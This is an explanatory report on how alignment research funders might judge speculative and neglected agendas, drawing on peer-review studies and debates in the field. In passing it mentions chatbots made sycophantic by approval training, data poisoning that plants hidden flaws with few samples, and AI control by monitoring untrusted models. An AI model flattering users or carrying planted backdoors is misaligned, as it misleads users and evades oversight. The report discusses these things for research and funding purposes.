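# How alignment funders should evaluate speculative and neglected research agendas

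## Who funds alignment research, and what makes an agenda speculative or neglected

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers shape a language model's behaviour indirectly. They choose an objective, train a neural network until it scores well, and accept whatever behaviour produced the score. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' research priorities for 2026, describes two ways this can go wrong. The objective may not capture what people meant, as when training on users' approval produces a chatbot that flatters them. Or many solutions may satisfy the objective, and the network may learn one that works in training but fails when conditions change.

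A research agenda is a line of work with a shared question, a method and an account of how success would help. It is larger than a single project. The account of how success would help is the agenda's theory of impact (grantmakers often write "theory of change"): the chain of steps by which a result would end up making AI systems safer. Five agendas come up often in arguments over funding:

- Mechanistic interpretability: taking a trained network apart to find which internal components carry out which computations.
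- Agent foundations: working out in mathematics and philosophy what an agent, a goal or a decision is, as groundwork for aligning very capable systems.
- Deep learning theory: explaining mathematically why training produces the networks it does, and how they will behave on new inputs.
- Brain-like AGI safety: finding the brain circuitry behind human social and moral instincts, so as to build something similar into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work.
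- Self-other overlap: training a model so that its internal representations of itself and of others grow more alike, in the hope that it will deceive less.

Alignment research agendas differ greatly in size. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that 100 to 200 full-time workers were reverse-engineering networks, the core of mechanistic interpretability, and that 10 to 50 were studying learning dynamics, which belongs to deep learning theory. Brain-like AGI safety had between one and five, chiefly Steven Byrnes, with funding from the Astera Institute. AE Studio, the software company behind self-other overlap, had about 15 people working on a whole programme of overlooked ideas and paid for them itself. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

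Mechanistic interpretability is an established agenda, with several funded teams, accepted methods and results that outsiders can judge. The other four are harder for a funder to evaluate, for somewhat different reasons.

### Who pays

AI companies employ much of the alignment workforce. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people, mostly in the companies' training teams, work on adjusting the behaviour of current models. The companies fund this work without grant applications, so the choice between established and unconventional agendas falls mainly to philanthropic and public funders, one of which is far larger than the rest.

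That funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected Coefficient to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026, including grants for policy and training programmes as well as alignment research. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies they gave the whole field roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024, less than Muehlhauser expected from Coefficient alone in 2026.

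Coefficient's staff acknowledge that, because funding is so concentrated, their blind spots become the field's, and that they were slow to act on the rising returns to technical safety work. They estimate that they can point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grant. Coefficient is recruiting those donors, so the estimate deserves some caution, but part of the reasoning is easy to check, which is that Good Ventures declines some kinds of grant and many grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source.

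The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total as £27 million, after OpenAI put in £5.6 million and Microsoft and others joined earlier backers such as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The project is also the main open competition with a published total through which company money reaches outside researchers. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a single $36 million grant, which is about the size of the entire fund.

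Several other funders matter more to unconventional agendas than their budgets suggest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on temporary grantmakers who work for a month or two. The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year, many of them from individuals. Manifund hosts regrantors, outside people who award a budget on a funder's behalf, and keeps *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants. In Arb's listing, SFF and Manifund both fund the work on learning dynamics, and SFF also funds the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt by three people to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds mostly through calls for proposals on questions it sets in advance.

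### The stock listings and the shortage of grantmakers

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Little of this money can be spent yet. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027.

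OpenAI has not gone public. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The delay affects the most-quoted forecast, in which Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projects about $40 billion a year of additional American philanthropy from AI wealth if both companies go public. Pollard cites a separate estimate of at least $37 billion by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe.

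Both numbers cover giving to every cause. Charities in global health and animal welfare are seeking money from the same donors, and nobody has published a firm figure for alignment's share. The value of the pledges also changes with Anthropic's share price. The stock was offered at $83, opened at $111.50, and had fallen to around $95 by the afternoon. Another problem, according to Stan, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on those companies' valuations.

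Muehlhauser, who oversees AI governance grants at Coefficient, thinks money is no longer the constraint. He writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, but very few people can find and vet places to put it. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year.

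His post is a job advertisement, and readers pushed back. One, who has served as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million and asked why Coefficient did not fund them. This reader argued that if SFF's part-timers can make such grants well with a month's work, the job is easy and Coefficient should do it too, and that otherwise SFF is doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may want other donors, have uses for the money that fall below Coefficient's bar, have received a grant too recently for staff to look again, or be waiting in the queue. Another reader divided the roughly 1,400 people in AI safety by the roughly 50 grantmakers, got 28 people per grantmaker, and saw no shortage of grantmakers. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the right comparison is with the people who could enter the field if someone funded them.

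The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of grantmaking. The critics have a point about topping up a well-known organisation, which takes little time. Investigating an unfamiliar idea from an unfamiliar person takes a lot, often for a small grant. If funders lack time to evaluate grants, a shortage of grantmakers will hurt speculative agendas most, however much money arrives. One commenter had the impression that funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. That would shorten the queue, but hurried evaluators may not be more favourable to unusual proposals.

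### The path of an application

The first round of the Alignment Project followed a fairly ordinary course, in which a funder decides how much to spend and on what kinds of work, then writes a call for proposals. The wording of the call already limits which research gets proposed. Schmidt Sciences, for example, welcomes proposals that don't exactly match any of its listed questions, as long as they advance the same scientific objective, but a researcher who thinks that objective is mistaken has no obvious place to apply.

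AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and kept 101. Those applicants then worked with AISI to improve their theory of impact, plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals in depth, and 60 received grants. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came at the first screen. If a process like this one penalises novelty, it may well reject novel proposals before anyone examines them in depth. At the in-depth stage, funders also have to decide how to appraise a plan that has no results behind it and whose judgement should prevail when reviewers disagree.

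After approving a grant, a funder must decide its size, its length, and how far the researchers may change course. It may choose staged funding, paying in instalments and deciding between them whether to continue. It may also set a stopping rule, a condition agreed before the grant begins that would end the funding. The funder must then interpret early results, which are often weak or ambiguous, in time to decide on renewal. Coefficient also uses renewals to scale up its best performers. Some of its renewals go through very quickly, while others involve long work with the grantee on strategy and hiring. Years later, a funder can review its record, including the proposals it rejected, to assess how well it chose.

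Some grants skip the first half of this path because Coefficient's staff increasingly identify a gap themselves, recruit a founder and help start the project. To free time for this, Muehlhauser's team closed an open call for governance proposals. The same trade-off applies in other areas, since an agenda that no strategist has thought of depends on someone still reading unsolicited applications.

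### Speculative, neglected, novel, illegible

People in the field often use "speculative" and "neglected" interchangeably, and a funder who does so will misjudge proposals.

A speculative agenda rests on central assumptions that nobody has tested, so its success is unlikely or its chance of success is hard to estimate. Such an agenda can still be well funded. Scientist AI, a project of computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero, aims to build a powerful AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and that could vet the actions other AI systems propose. Nobody has shown that a system can be that capable without becoming an agent. Yet Arb lists six backers, including the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, and AISI has since added a grant. Arb also put the staff at one to ten people, so a funder who went by headcount alone would have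 grouped Scientist AI with brain-like AGI safety.

An agenda is neglected when it gets too little money or labour relative to its promise. Conventional agendas can be neglected too, and defence against data poisoning is a good candidate. Attackers slip malicious examples into a model's training data to plant a hidden flaw, and defenders try to detect the examples and filter them out. Arb counted 5 to 20 people working on such defences. The methods are ordinary machine learning and security work, and a funder can probably tell what a grant achieved, because a detector either catches the planted examples or misses them. The threat also looks serious. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples regardless of the model's size. Whether 20 people are too few still depends on how promising the work is, which funders have to judge for themselves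 because a headcount doesn't measure it.

Researchers who study science measure novelty by how far research departs from earlier work, such as by combining topics or cited journals for the first time. One Alignment Project grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Their project would probably score as fairly novel on such a measure. But the tools are decades old and the applicants hold named chairs, so funding it takes much less courage than one might expect for a novel project.

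Work is legible when a non-specialist funder can easily assess it through papers, benchmarks or credentials. Agent foundations is the usual example of illegible work. Alex Altair, who works in the area, titled an essay on it "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science". A funder may be told that a proof in this area is correct and still have no idea whether it matters. Legibility depends on the assessor's expertise, so hiring a specialist can solve this problem, but expertise alone can't test an agenda's untested assumptions. Illegible work also tends to be left out of overviews of the field. Arb's reviewers tried to include it but admit that they mostly captured problems on which one could already write a paper.

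Grantmakers and researchers dispute whether unconventional work as a whole gets too little money. Whether a particular agenda deserves more depends on its marginal value, meaning what the next dollar or researcher would achieve, and neglect is only one factor in that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agenda's output is *P* ln *n*, where *P* is its promise and *n* is the number of people working on it. The next person then adds about *P*/*n*. If one agenda has 150 people and another has three, a newcomer adds fifty times as much to the smaller one when the two are equally promising, but the same amount to either when the smaller one is fifty times less promising. Differences that large are plausible among untested ideas. The formula may also overstate the value of joining small agendas, since some need a critical mass of people before anything works.

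Researchers also leave fields for good reasons. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable features, and gave the approach lower priority. If other teams do the same, sparse autoencoders will come to look neglected, for reasons that have already been published. An agenda can also look neglected because nobody suitable is available to hire, or because a company is doing the work without publishing it. Even AE Studio, which calls its programme the "neglected approaches" approach, does not select on neglect alone. It looks for overlooked methods that would make AI systems more capable as well as better aligned, so that developers would have their own reason to adopt them.

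## Checking whether a selection process penalises novel work

A funder who suspects that reviewers are rejecting unusual proposals needs a way to identify such proposals without relying on the same reviewers. Researchers who study science funding measure novelty, because they can do so as soon as someone submits a proposal or publishes a paper. They can't identify a breakthrough that early, because a breakthrough is a result that opens a new direction for later work, and that work doesn't exist yet. In their review of this literature, *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) treat novelty as raising the odds of a breakthrough, but stress that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

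### Measures of novelty

Most measures of novelty are based on the idea that new knowledge comes from combining existing pieces of knowledge in a way nobody has tried. They differ in what counts as a piece of knowledge.

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if the two were far apart. To measure the distance, they profiled each journal by how often papers cite it alongside every other journal, then scored each new pair as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two profiles. A pair scores close to 1 if the journals come from unconnected fields and close to 0 if they come from the same literature. The most novel papers get more citations on average than other papers, but they are also more likely to end up among the least cited. They tend to appear in less prestigious journals,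 and their citations come slowly and often from outside their own field. A reviewer who judges applicants by recent citation counts will therefore tend to undervalue people who do this kind of work.

Brian Uzzi and colleagues used the same kind of journal pairs but measured how much rarer each pair was than chance would predict. They took a paper's median pair as a measure of its conventionality and the pair at its 10th percentile as a measure of its novelty. The most-cited papers were highly conventional, with a small share of unusual pairs. In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) reproduced the link between this measure and citations on almost 38 million papers. If the same holds for proposals, rewarding novelty alone would be a poor way for funders to find work that will be highly cited.

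Measures based on journal pairs miss everything published outside journals. Ke and colleagues followed Uzzi's procedure and so excluded conference papers, books and book chapters, which made up about 10% of all references. The excluded share would be much larger in machine learning, where researchers publish mostly at conferences and as preprints.

In biomedicine, researchers can measure novelty with keywords instead. Librarians label papers with terms from a fixed medical vocabulary of 26,579 entries, and they can label proposals in the same way. A proposal's novelty is the share of its pairs of terms that no earlier paper had combined. A proposal with *N* terms contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 12 terms contains 66. However, few fields have such a vocabulary, and the measure can't detect an idea too new to have a keyword.

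The newest measures use the text of papers and proposals. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers searched titles and abstracts for words and phrases that had never appeared before, and counted how many later papers reused them. Their measure was better than citation-based ones at identifying papers that later won Nobel Prizes. It can still count a new name as a new idea, or miss a new idea expressed in familiar words. A related method uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures how far that text is from earlier ones. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to 8,715 education grants from the US National Science Foundation, comparing each grant with those the same division had funded before.

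### The disruption index and the claim of decline

The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, describes what happened after a paper came out. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the paper and its references, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The index is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

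A score of 1 means later researchers cited the paper but not its predecessors. A score of −1 means they always cited it together with its predecessors, as they would with work that consolidates a field. Since the index needs years of citations, a funder can apply it to old grants but not to new proposals.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk used it in 2023 to argue that science had become less disruptive. Across about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average score fell steeply over several decades. Franzoni and Veugelers cite this result as one reason people worry that science funding has become too cautious.

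In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged this result over the quality of the reference data. Citation databases list many documents, especially older ones, as having no references. For such a document *b* and *c* are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. These entries became rarer over time, which pulled the average down. Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to this effect, and found that most of the original documents did contain references. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a meaningful decline remains after removing the faulty entries. The dispute makes the size of the decline uncertain. Even a large decline wouldn't show that funders caused it, which would require evidence about how they select work.

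### What happens to novel proposals

The closest thing to an experiment is a grant competition on endocrine-related disease at Harvard Medical School, which Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped to run and described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals, drawn at random from 150. The reviewers scored them from 1 to 10, working alone and without knowing who had written them. Using the keyword measure, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, if the two were alike in topic, presentation and the author's publication record. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the effect. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

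This is a large penalty, but it is less certain than the randomised design suggests. The researchers randomised who read each proposal, but they couldn't randomise how novel it was. They also had the necessary background on authors for only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviews each. Without adjusting for topic, presentation and author, the penalty was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The novel proposals therefore scored about as well as the others, and worse only than a statistical model predicted. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments make the comparison fair, and the estimate held steady when they added more. A sceptic could still doubt an estimate that grows tenfold after adjustments based on about 50 proposals.

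The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, is a harder test of the idea that funders can fix the problem by asking for bold work. It started in 2007 with the motto "high risk/high gain". In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), Veugelers, Wang and Stephan examined about 8,700 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They had no access to the proposals, so they checked whether each applicant had published at least one paper in the top 1% for novelty in the previous five years, and found that about one in seven had.

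Here too the raw success rates differed little. The penalty appeared when the researchers compared applicants with the same field, country, career stage and number of publications. Number of publications matters because people who publish more are more likely to have at least one highly novel paper. The estimated penalty would reduce a typical 10% chance of funding to about 7%. Adjusting for highly cited papers as well barely changed the estimate, and the penalty also applied to applicants who had such papers. The estimate was somewhat larger for early-career applicants than for senior ones, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers and colleagues, 2025), adds that the penalty was stronger for applicants outside the top host institutions. A panel member quoted in the earlier version advised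 against being fooled by the ERC adage "high risk, high gain".

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found a larger effect in Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative breakthrough research. They counted a scientist as novel only if later researchers had reused the new combination of journals at least 20 times, which excludes much pointless novelty. Proposals with a novel lead applicant scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to win. The raw data also show a gap, with about 10 of some 35 such proposals succeeding, compared with nearly half of the rest. The number of cases is small, and the difference in scores is only just statistically significant. Teams in which up to a third of the members were novel were not clearly penalised.

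Neither study can show whether the penalty arises during discussion, because the researchers didn't have each reviewer's scores. Thomas Feliciani and colleagues had those scores for ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. Relative to the overall funding rate of 21.4%, that is a reduction of about 7% to 9%. This is probably the most useful study for a funder, because it measures the proposals themselves and compares similar ones. Its estimate of the penalty is also the smallest.

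A funder can penalise bold work later, too, when a grant comes up for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding cycles of the R01, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

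| How they measured risk | Fall in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Results that were extreme hits or flops | 9.5 |
| Disruptive results | 11.1 |
| A pivot from the investigator's earlier work | 6.9 |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 |

Novelty by itself went with higher renewal rates, so a funder can't assume that novelty and risk are the same thing. These measures are also based on what a grant produced, so a grant that failed counts as risky, and a funder who declines to renew it isn't necessarily timid. Azoulay and Greenblatt concede that some of the penalty on risky grants may be deserved. They suspect that it is too large, partly because patents from companies and others cite work from renewed risky grants more often than work from renewed safe ones. We would expect this if risky grants had to meet a higher standard for renewal, but it doesn't show how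 the grants that narrowly missed that standard would have done.

Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that the evidence consistently shows a disadvantage for novel work, though they are not quite neutral, since each co-wrote one of the studies above. Azoulay and Greenblatt, by contrast, call the evidence that peer review punishes risk surprisingly thin. Ke and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which competitive grants led to more novel work than internal university funding did, but only among high-status researchers. A fair reading seems to be that the penalty is modest and falls mainly on the most novel proposals and on people without a strong reputation.

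### Why reviewers might mark novelty down

Franzoni and Veugelers describe many of the proposed causes as possible rather than proved. One of the better supported is the weight reviewers give to feasibility. When reviewers score criteria separately, the strength of a proposal's approach and methods counts about twice as much towards their verdict as its potential impact. An early-stage idea is usually weakest on method and strongest on impact, so this weighting works against it even if every score is fair.

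Scoring forms can make this worse. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 2. The first is worth 5 units on average and the second 1.8. A reviewer who has to give a single score for impact, on a scale of 1 to 6, may well give the first project a low mark because it will probably fail. The form then doesn't record that the reviewer saw a possible breakthrough.

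Criticism also seems to carry more weight than praise. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers mock comments from a colleague and varied the risks and weaknesses described in them. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did. Critics can find many risks to mention in a proposal with untested assumptions.

The explanation that best fits the Novo Nordisk result is that a panel seeking agreement tends towards proposals nobody minds. Averaging scores without a meeting can have a similar effect, according to Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) in *Choose Your Moments*, because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. They found that scientists put some value on disagreement among reviewers. In the abstract carried by the Innovation Growth Lab, they estimate that accounting for this preference would change marginal decisions on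 10% of projects.

The Harvard experiment doesn't fit this explanation, however. Reviewers there disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, and they penalised novel proposals even though they never met. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and think that experts misjudge ideas outside what they know. If both studies are right, the penalty arises at different stages in different review processes, so abolishing panel meetings might not remove it.

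Reviewers are also short of time. An ERC panel reads 100 to 200 applications in its first stage, which makes it tempting to look up citation counts, and those are slow to reflect novel work. Veugelers and colleagues found no significant difference between the two stages in the penalty for novel work, although they had expected a larger penalty in the first.

Applicants also adapt to the selection process. Many early-career researchers who reached the ERC's second stage but were not funded cut back on highly novel work in the following years, perhaps to prepare a safer application. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) writes after almost four decades as an applicant and evaluator that honest proposals on open questions tend to score lower because applicants can't specify the outcome. He offers no data. He also raises a newer worry that AI writing tools may favour approaches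 already common in existing text, which would remove some novelty from proposals before reviewers see them.

### Reasons to think that some of the penalty is deserved

None of these studies shows that funders would get better science by choosing more novel proposals, because that would require knowing how the rejected work would have turned out.

Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of new research falls steeply as researchers move further from their own earlier work, and that this "pivot penalty" has grown over time. It applies to an interpretability researcher who takes up agent foundations, but not to someone who has worked on agent foundations for ten years. A reviewer who hesitates over an applicant from another field has some evidence for doing so. Part of the penalty could come from readers being slower to notice a newcomer's papers.

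Novel work also fails more often. In a study of biomedical chemistry, Jacob Foster and colleagues found that papers linking substances nobody had connected before were more likely to have high impact, but that for an individual scientist the extra reward didn't make up for the extra risk of failure. A funder with many grants can absorb more failures than a scientist with one career, so this finding is a better explanation of why scientists avoid such work than a reason for funders to avoid it.

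Franzoni and Veugelers say that many novel proposals have no significant potential, and that whether openness to novelty yields more breakthroughs is still an empirical question. Gao and colleagues found only weak and uneven links between the novelty of education proposals and the researchers' later publications and citations. They could study only funded proposals, which may have been the safest of the novel ones.

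Some evidence points the other way. Albert Banal-Estañol and colleagues studied a British research council that was less likely to fund interdisciplinary teams, and found that the ones it did fund tended to be more successful than others. This suggests that the council held interdisciplinary teams to too high a standard. To learn whether a penalty is a mistake, a funder needs this kind of comparison, which requires a reasonable measure of success.

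### What carries over to alignment

The studies above all cover established sciences, mostly medicine, and most concern large public agencies. Some of the causes probably still apply to alignment funders, since they depend on how people read proposals. The UK AI Security Institute made most of its rejections at its first screen, where feasibility was one of the criteria. If its assessors weigh feasibility as heavily as medical reviewers do, an agenda with untested assumptions starts at a disadvantage.

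The panel effect applies less well to alignment funding. Several alignment funders rely on individual grantmakers, such as the regrantors on Manifund, so there may be no meeting in which panel members persuade each other to reject a strange idea. Some of these grantmakers deliberately look for overlooked work, and they could just as easily be biased in favour of novelty as against it.

A penalty on novel work would do more harm in alignment than in medicine, because alignment has so few funders. A biologist rejected by one agency can often apply to another whose reviewers have different tastes, but an alignment researcher rejected by Coefficient Giving has far fewer other funders to try, and those funders have much less money.

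A penalty on novel work would also be harder to detect in alignment. At the ERC, it appeared only when researchers compared applicants with similar fields, career stages and numbers of publications. That is difficult in alignment because many researchers publish on forums or not at all. Citations are a poor guide too, since a highly cited paper may have done little for safety. Without a reliable measure of quality, a funder also can't check whether the novel work it supported turned out better. Novelty is easier to measure, since a funder can follow Gao and colleagues and compare each proposal's text with those it funded earlier. In a field this young, though, the earlier set may be so small that almost any proposal looks new.

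A more basic limitation is that these checks look for a penalty on novelty, while alignment funders are worried about neglecting speculative work, which isn't quite the same thing. Agent foundations and brain-like AGI safety are years old, so a proposal in either area could resemble a dozen earlier ones and score low on every measure above, yet still be speculative and short of money. A funder that checks only for a penalty on novelty could find none and still be neglecting the agendas it set out to protect. It makes sense to have staff label past proposals as speculative or not, without seeing the funding decisions, and to run every check with these labels as well as with the novelty scores.

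### Signs to look for in a funder's own files

Outsiders can see which proposals a funder accepted, but usually only the funder has the rejected ones and the reviewers' scores. A small funder may have too few proposals for a firm statistical answer, and a difference may simply mean that the novel proposals were weaker. Still, the studies suggest several patterns that are worth a look:

- Proposals had the same average score before the panel met, but the novel ones won less often afterwards. This is the Novo Nordisk pattern, and it points to the discussion rather than to the reviewers.
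- Scores rise with moderate novelty and then fall among the most novel fifth. An average over all proposals can hide this.
- Feasibility scores predict the final decisions much better than impact scores do.
- Reviewers often reject unusual proposals over one objection or a lack of preliminary results, while conventional proposals with equally serious weaknesses get through.
- Novel proposals do well when they come from famous applicants or institutions and badly otherwise. Reviewers may then be relying on reputation because they can't judge the idea.
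- Rejected applicants return with a safer version of the same project, or with a different and more ordinary one.
- Grants with mixed but ambitious results lose their funding more often than grants with steady, minor ones.

The first screen needs a different check because its reviewers may not record scores. A funder can take a random sample of the proposals it rejected at that stage, mix in some that passed, remove the names, and ask a specialist who doesn't know the outcomes to read them all carefully. If the specialist would have kept many of the unusual rejects and few of the ordinary ones, the screen is probably too harsh on unusual work. This check will still miss researchers who saw the call for proposals but never applied because they thought their idea had no chance.

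## Dividing the budget between established and unconventional agendas

A funder with fair reviewers could still give unconventional agendas very little, because it usually divides its budget between kinds of work before reviewers read any proposals. People in alignment disagree sharply about that split, and most have a stake in it because they run, fund or work on one of the competing agendas.

### The case for a larger unconventional share

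AE Studio, the company behind self-other overlap, argues that the space of plausible directions is vast and mostly unexplored, while "talent and funding concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas". It proposes trying many neglected approaches, each with a small chance of being the one that matters. It also says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve alignment before AGI. That may be true, but a researcher who doubts current methods could have even less confidence in the alternatives, for example giving the established agendas an 8% chance of success and agent foundations 1%.

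In May 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong that job and funding incentives are "biased against research ambition". He meant work on fundamental problems whose solution would greatly improve our ability to control AI. His examples of ambitious work worth doing were some interpretability, deep learning theory, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AGI. He guessed that the gap in expected value between ambitious and incremental work is larger than one critic in the thread believed.

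A commenter replied that Byrnes does have funding. Braun agreed that all four directions get some money, but said his point was about what researchers give up. He expects Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much at an AI company doing less ambitious safety research. He added that he wasn't claiming grantmakers could easily fix this, because ambitious proposals rarely have good short-term milestones. On this reading, his complaint is partly about pay, and a funder could partly address it by paying existing grantees more, without backing any new agenda.

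John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, criticized the field in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024), comparing it to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see. Researchers who pick tractable problems get results, the results attract money and recruits, and the recruits learn from those results what alignment research is. So the field can drift towards easy problems without anyone choosing it. The mechanism is plausible, but established agendas would also have grown if the tractable problems were the important ones, so their growth alone doesn't show that Wentworth is right.

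Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that work on legible problems could have little value or even do harm. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until someone solves it. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't understand. Dai would rather see people make those illegible problems legible.

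Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting to deploy until legible problems are solved, and so far they mostly haven't. *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), observed that developers had failed to build models that reliably follow their own safety specifications. Any executive can understand that problem, and companies released the models anyway. If they will deploy either way, solving a legible problem is a pure gain. The argument would get stronger if leaders became more cautious as the stakes rose.

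An anonymous regrantor goes furthest, in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, published in August 2026. The regrantor thinks that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if built at anything like the current level of alignment theory. It follows that a funder should look for work that might still apply to such systems, such as Wentworth's research and the learning-theoretic agenda. The regrantor mostly won't fund three popular kinds of work:

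- Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which can give a warning but can't fix a misaligned system.
- AI control, which tries to stop untrusted models from doing harm by monitoring and restricting them. Its founders acknowledge that it isn't enough for superintelligence.
- Interpretability, which the regrantor expects to help developers build more capable systems before it helps anyone align them.

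The regrantor also reports seeing many of the best cheap opportunities go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious projects. This is one person's impression, and the regrantor doesn't list the opportunities or say how they turned out. It is fairly plausible for grants of the size the regrantor makes, mostly under $50,000, because large funders are short of staff.

### The case against

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied to Braun that he couldn't think of ambitious directions he wished the community encouraged more strongly. He considers LessWrong's readers "overall too enthusiastic and credulous" about new ambitious ideas, though he said he was glad that people had pursued the unconventional mathematical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He agreed that jobs pull people away from ambitious work, since many are at AI companies, but he mostly rejected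 the claim about funding. Shlegeris benefits from the present split. Redwood pioneered AI control, and Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

His main example is mechanistic interpretability. He thinks it was probably bad for the field overall, because of what the people who went into it could have done instead. He also thinks its air of ambition made the research worse, and wishes its researchers had either turned to practical uses sooner or been much more careful in claiming progress.

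Interpretability is a good test case because it was a speculative agenda before it became an established one. It grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, and Neel Nanda, one of its founding figures, now thinks its most ambitious goal is probably out of reach. But most of the time that could have gone to other agendas was spent during the expansion. Ten people who test an idea for three years use 30 person-years, while 150 people use 450. Its history is therefore a better argument against expanding an untested agenda quickly than against starting one.

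Another commenter in Braun's thread thought that money for ambitious research exists but that the bar is higher, which "seems reasonable". Ambitious research is harder to do well, and the people who attempt it often have the least experience. A funder should take that into account, but only once. A funder that lowers its estimate of a project's chance of success because the applicant is inexperienced, and then also demands a higher expected value than it would from an ordinary project, penalises the same weakness twice.

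A more specific worry is that theoretical work can lack feedback. In a discussion of Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a member of PIBBSS, an organisation that supports interdisciplinary safety research, recalled many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling but never became productive because nothing forced researchers to make them concrete. PIBBSS concluded that theory needs regular contact with experiments, and continued to support ambitious "theory-first" work. This objection is more useful to a funder than a general suspicion of ambition, because the funder can ask applicants what observation would change their theory.

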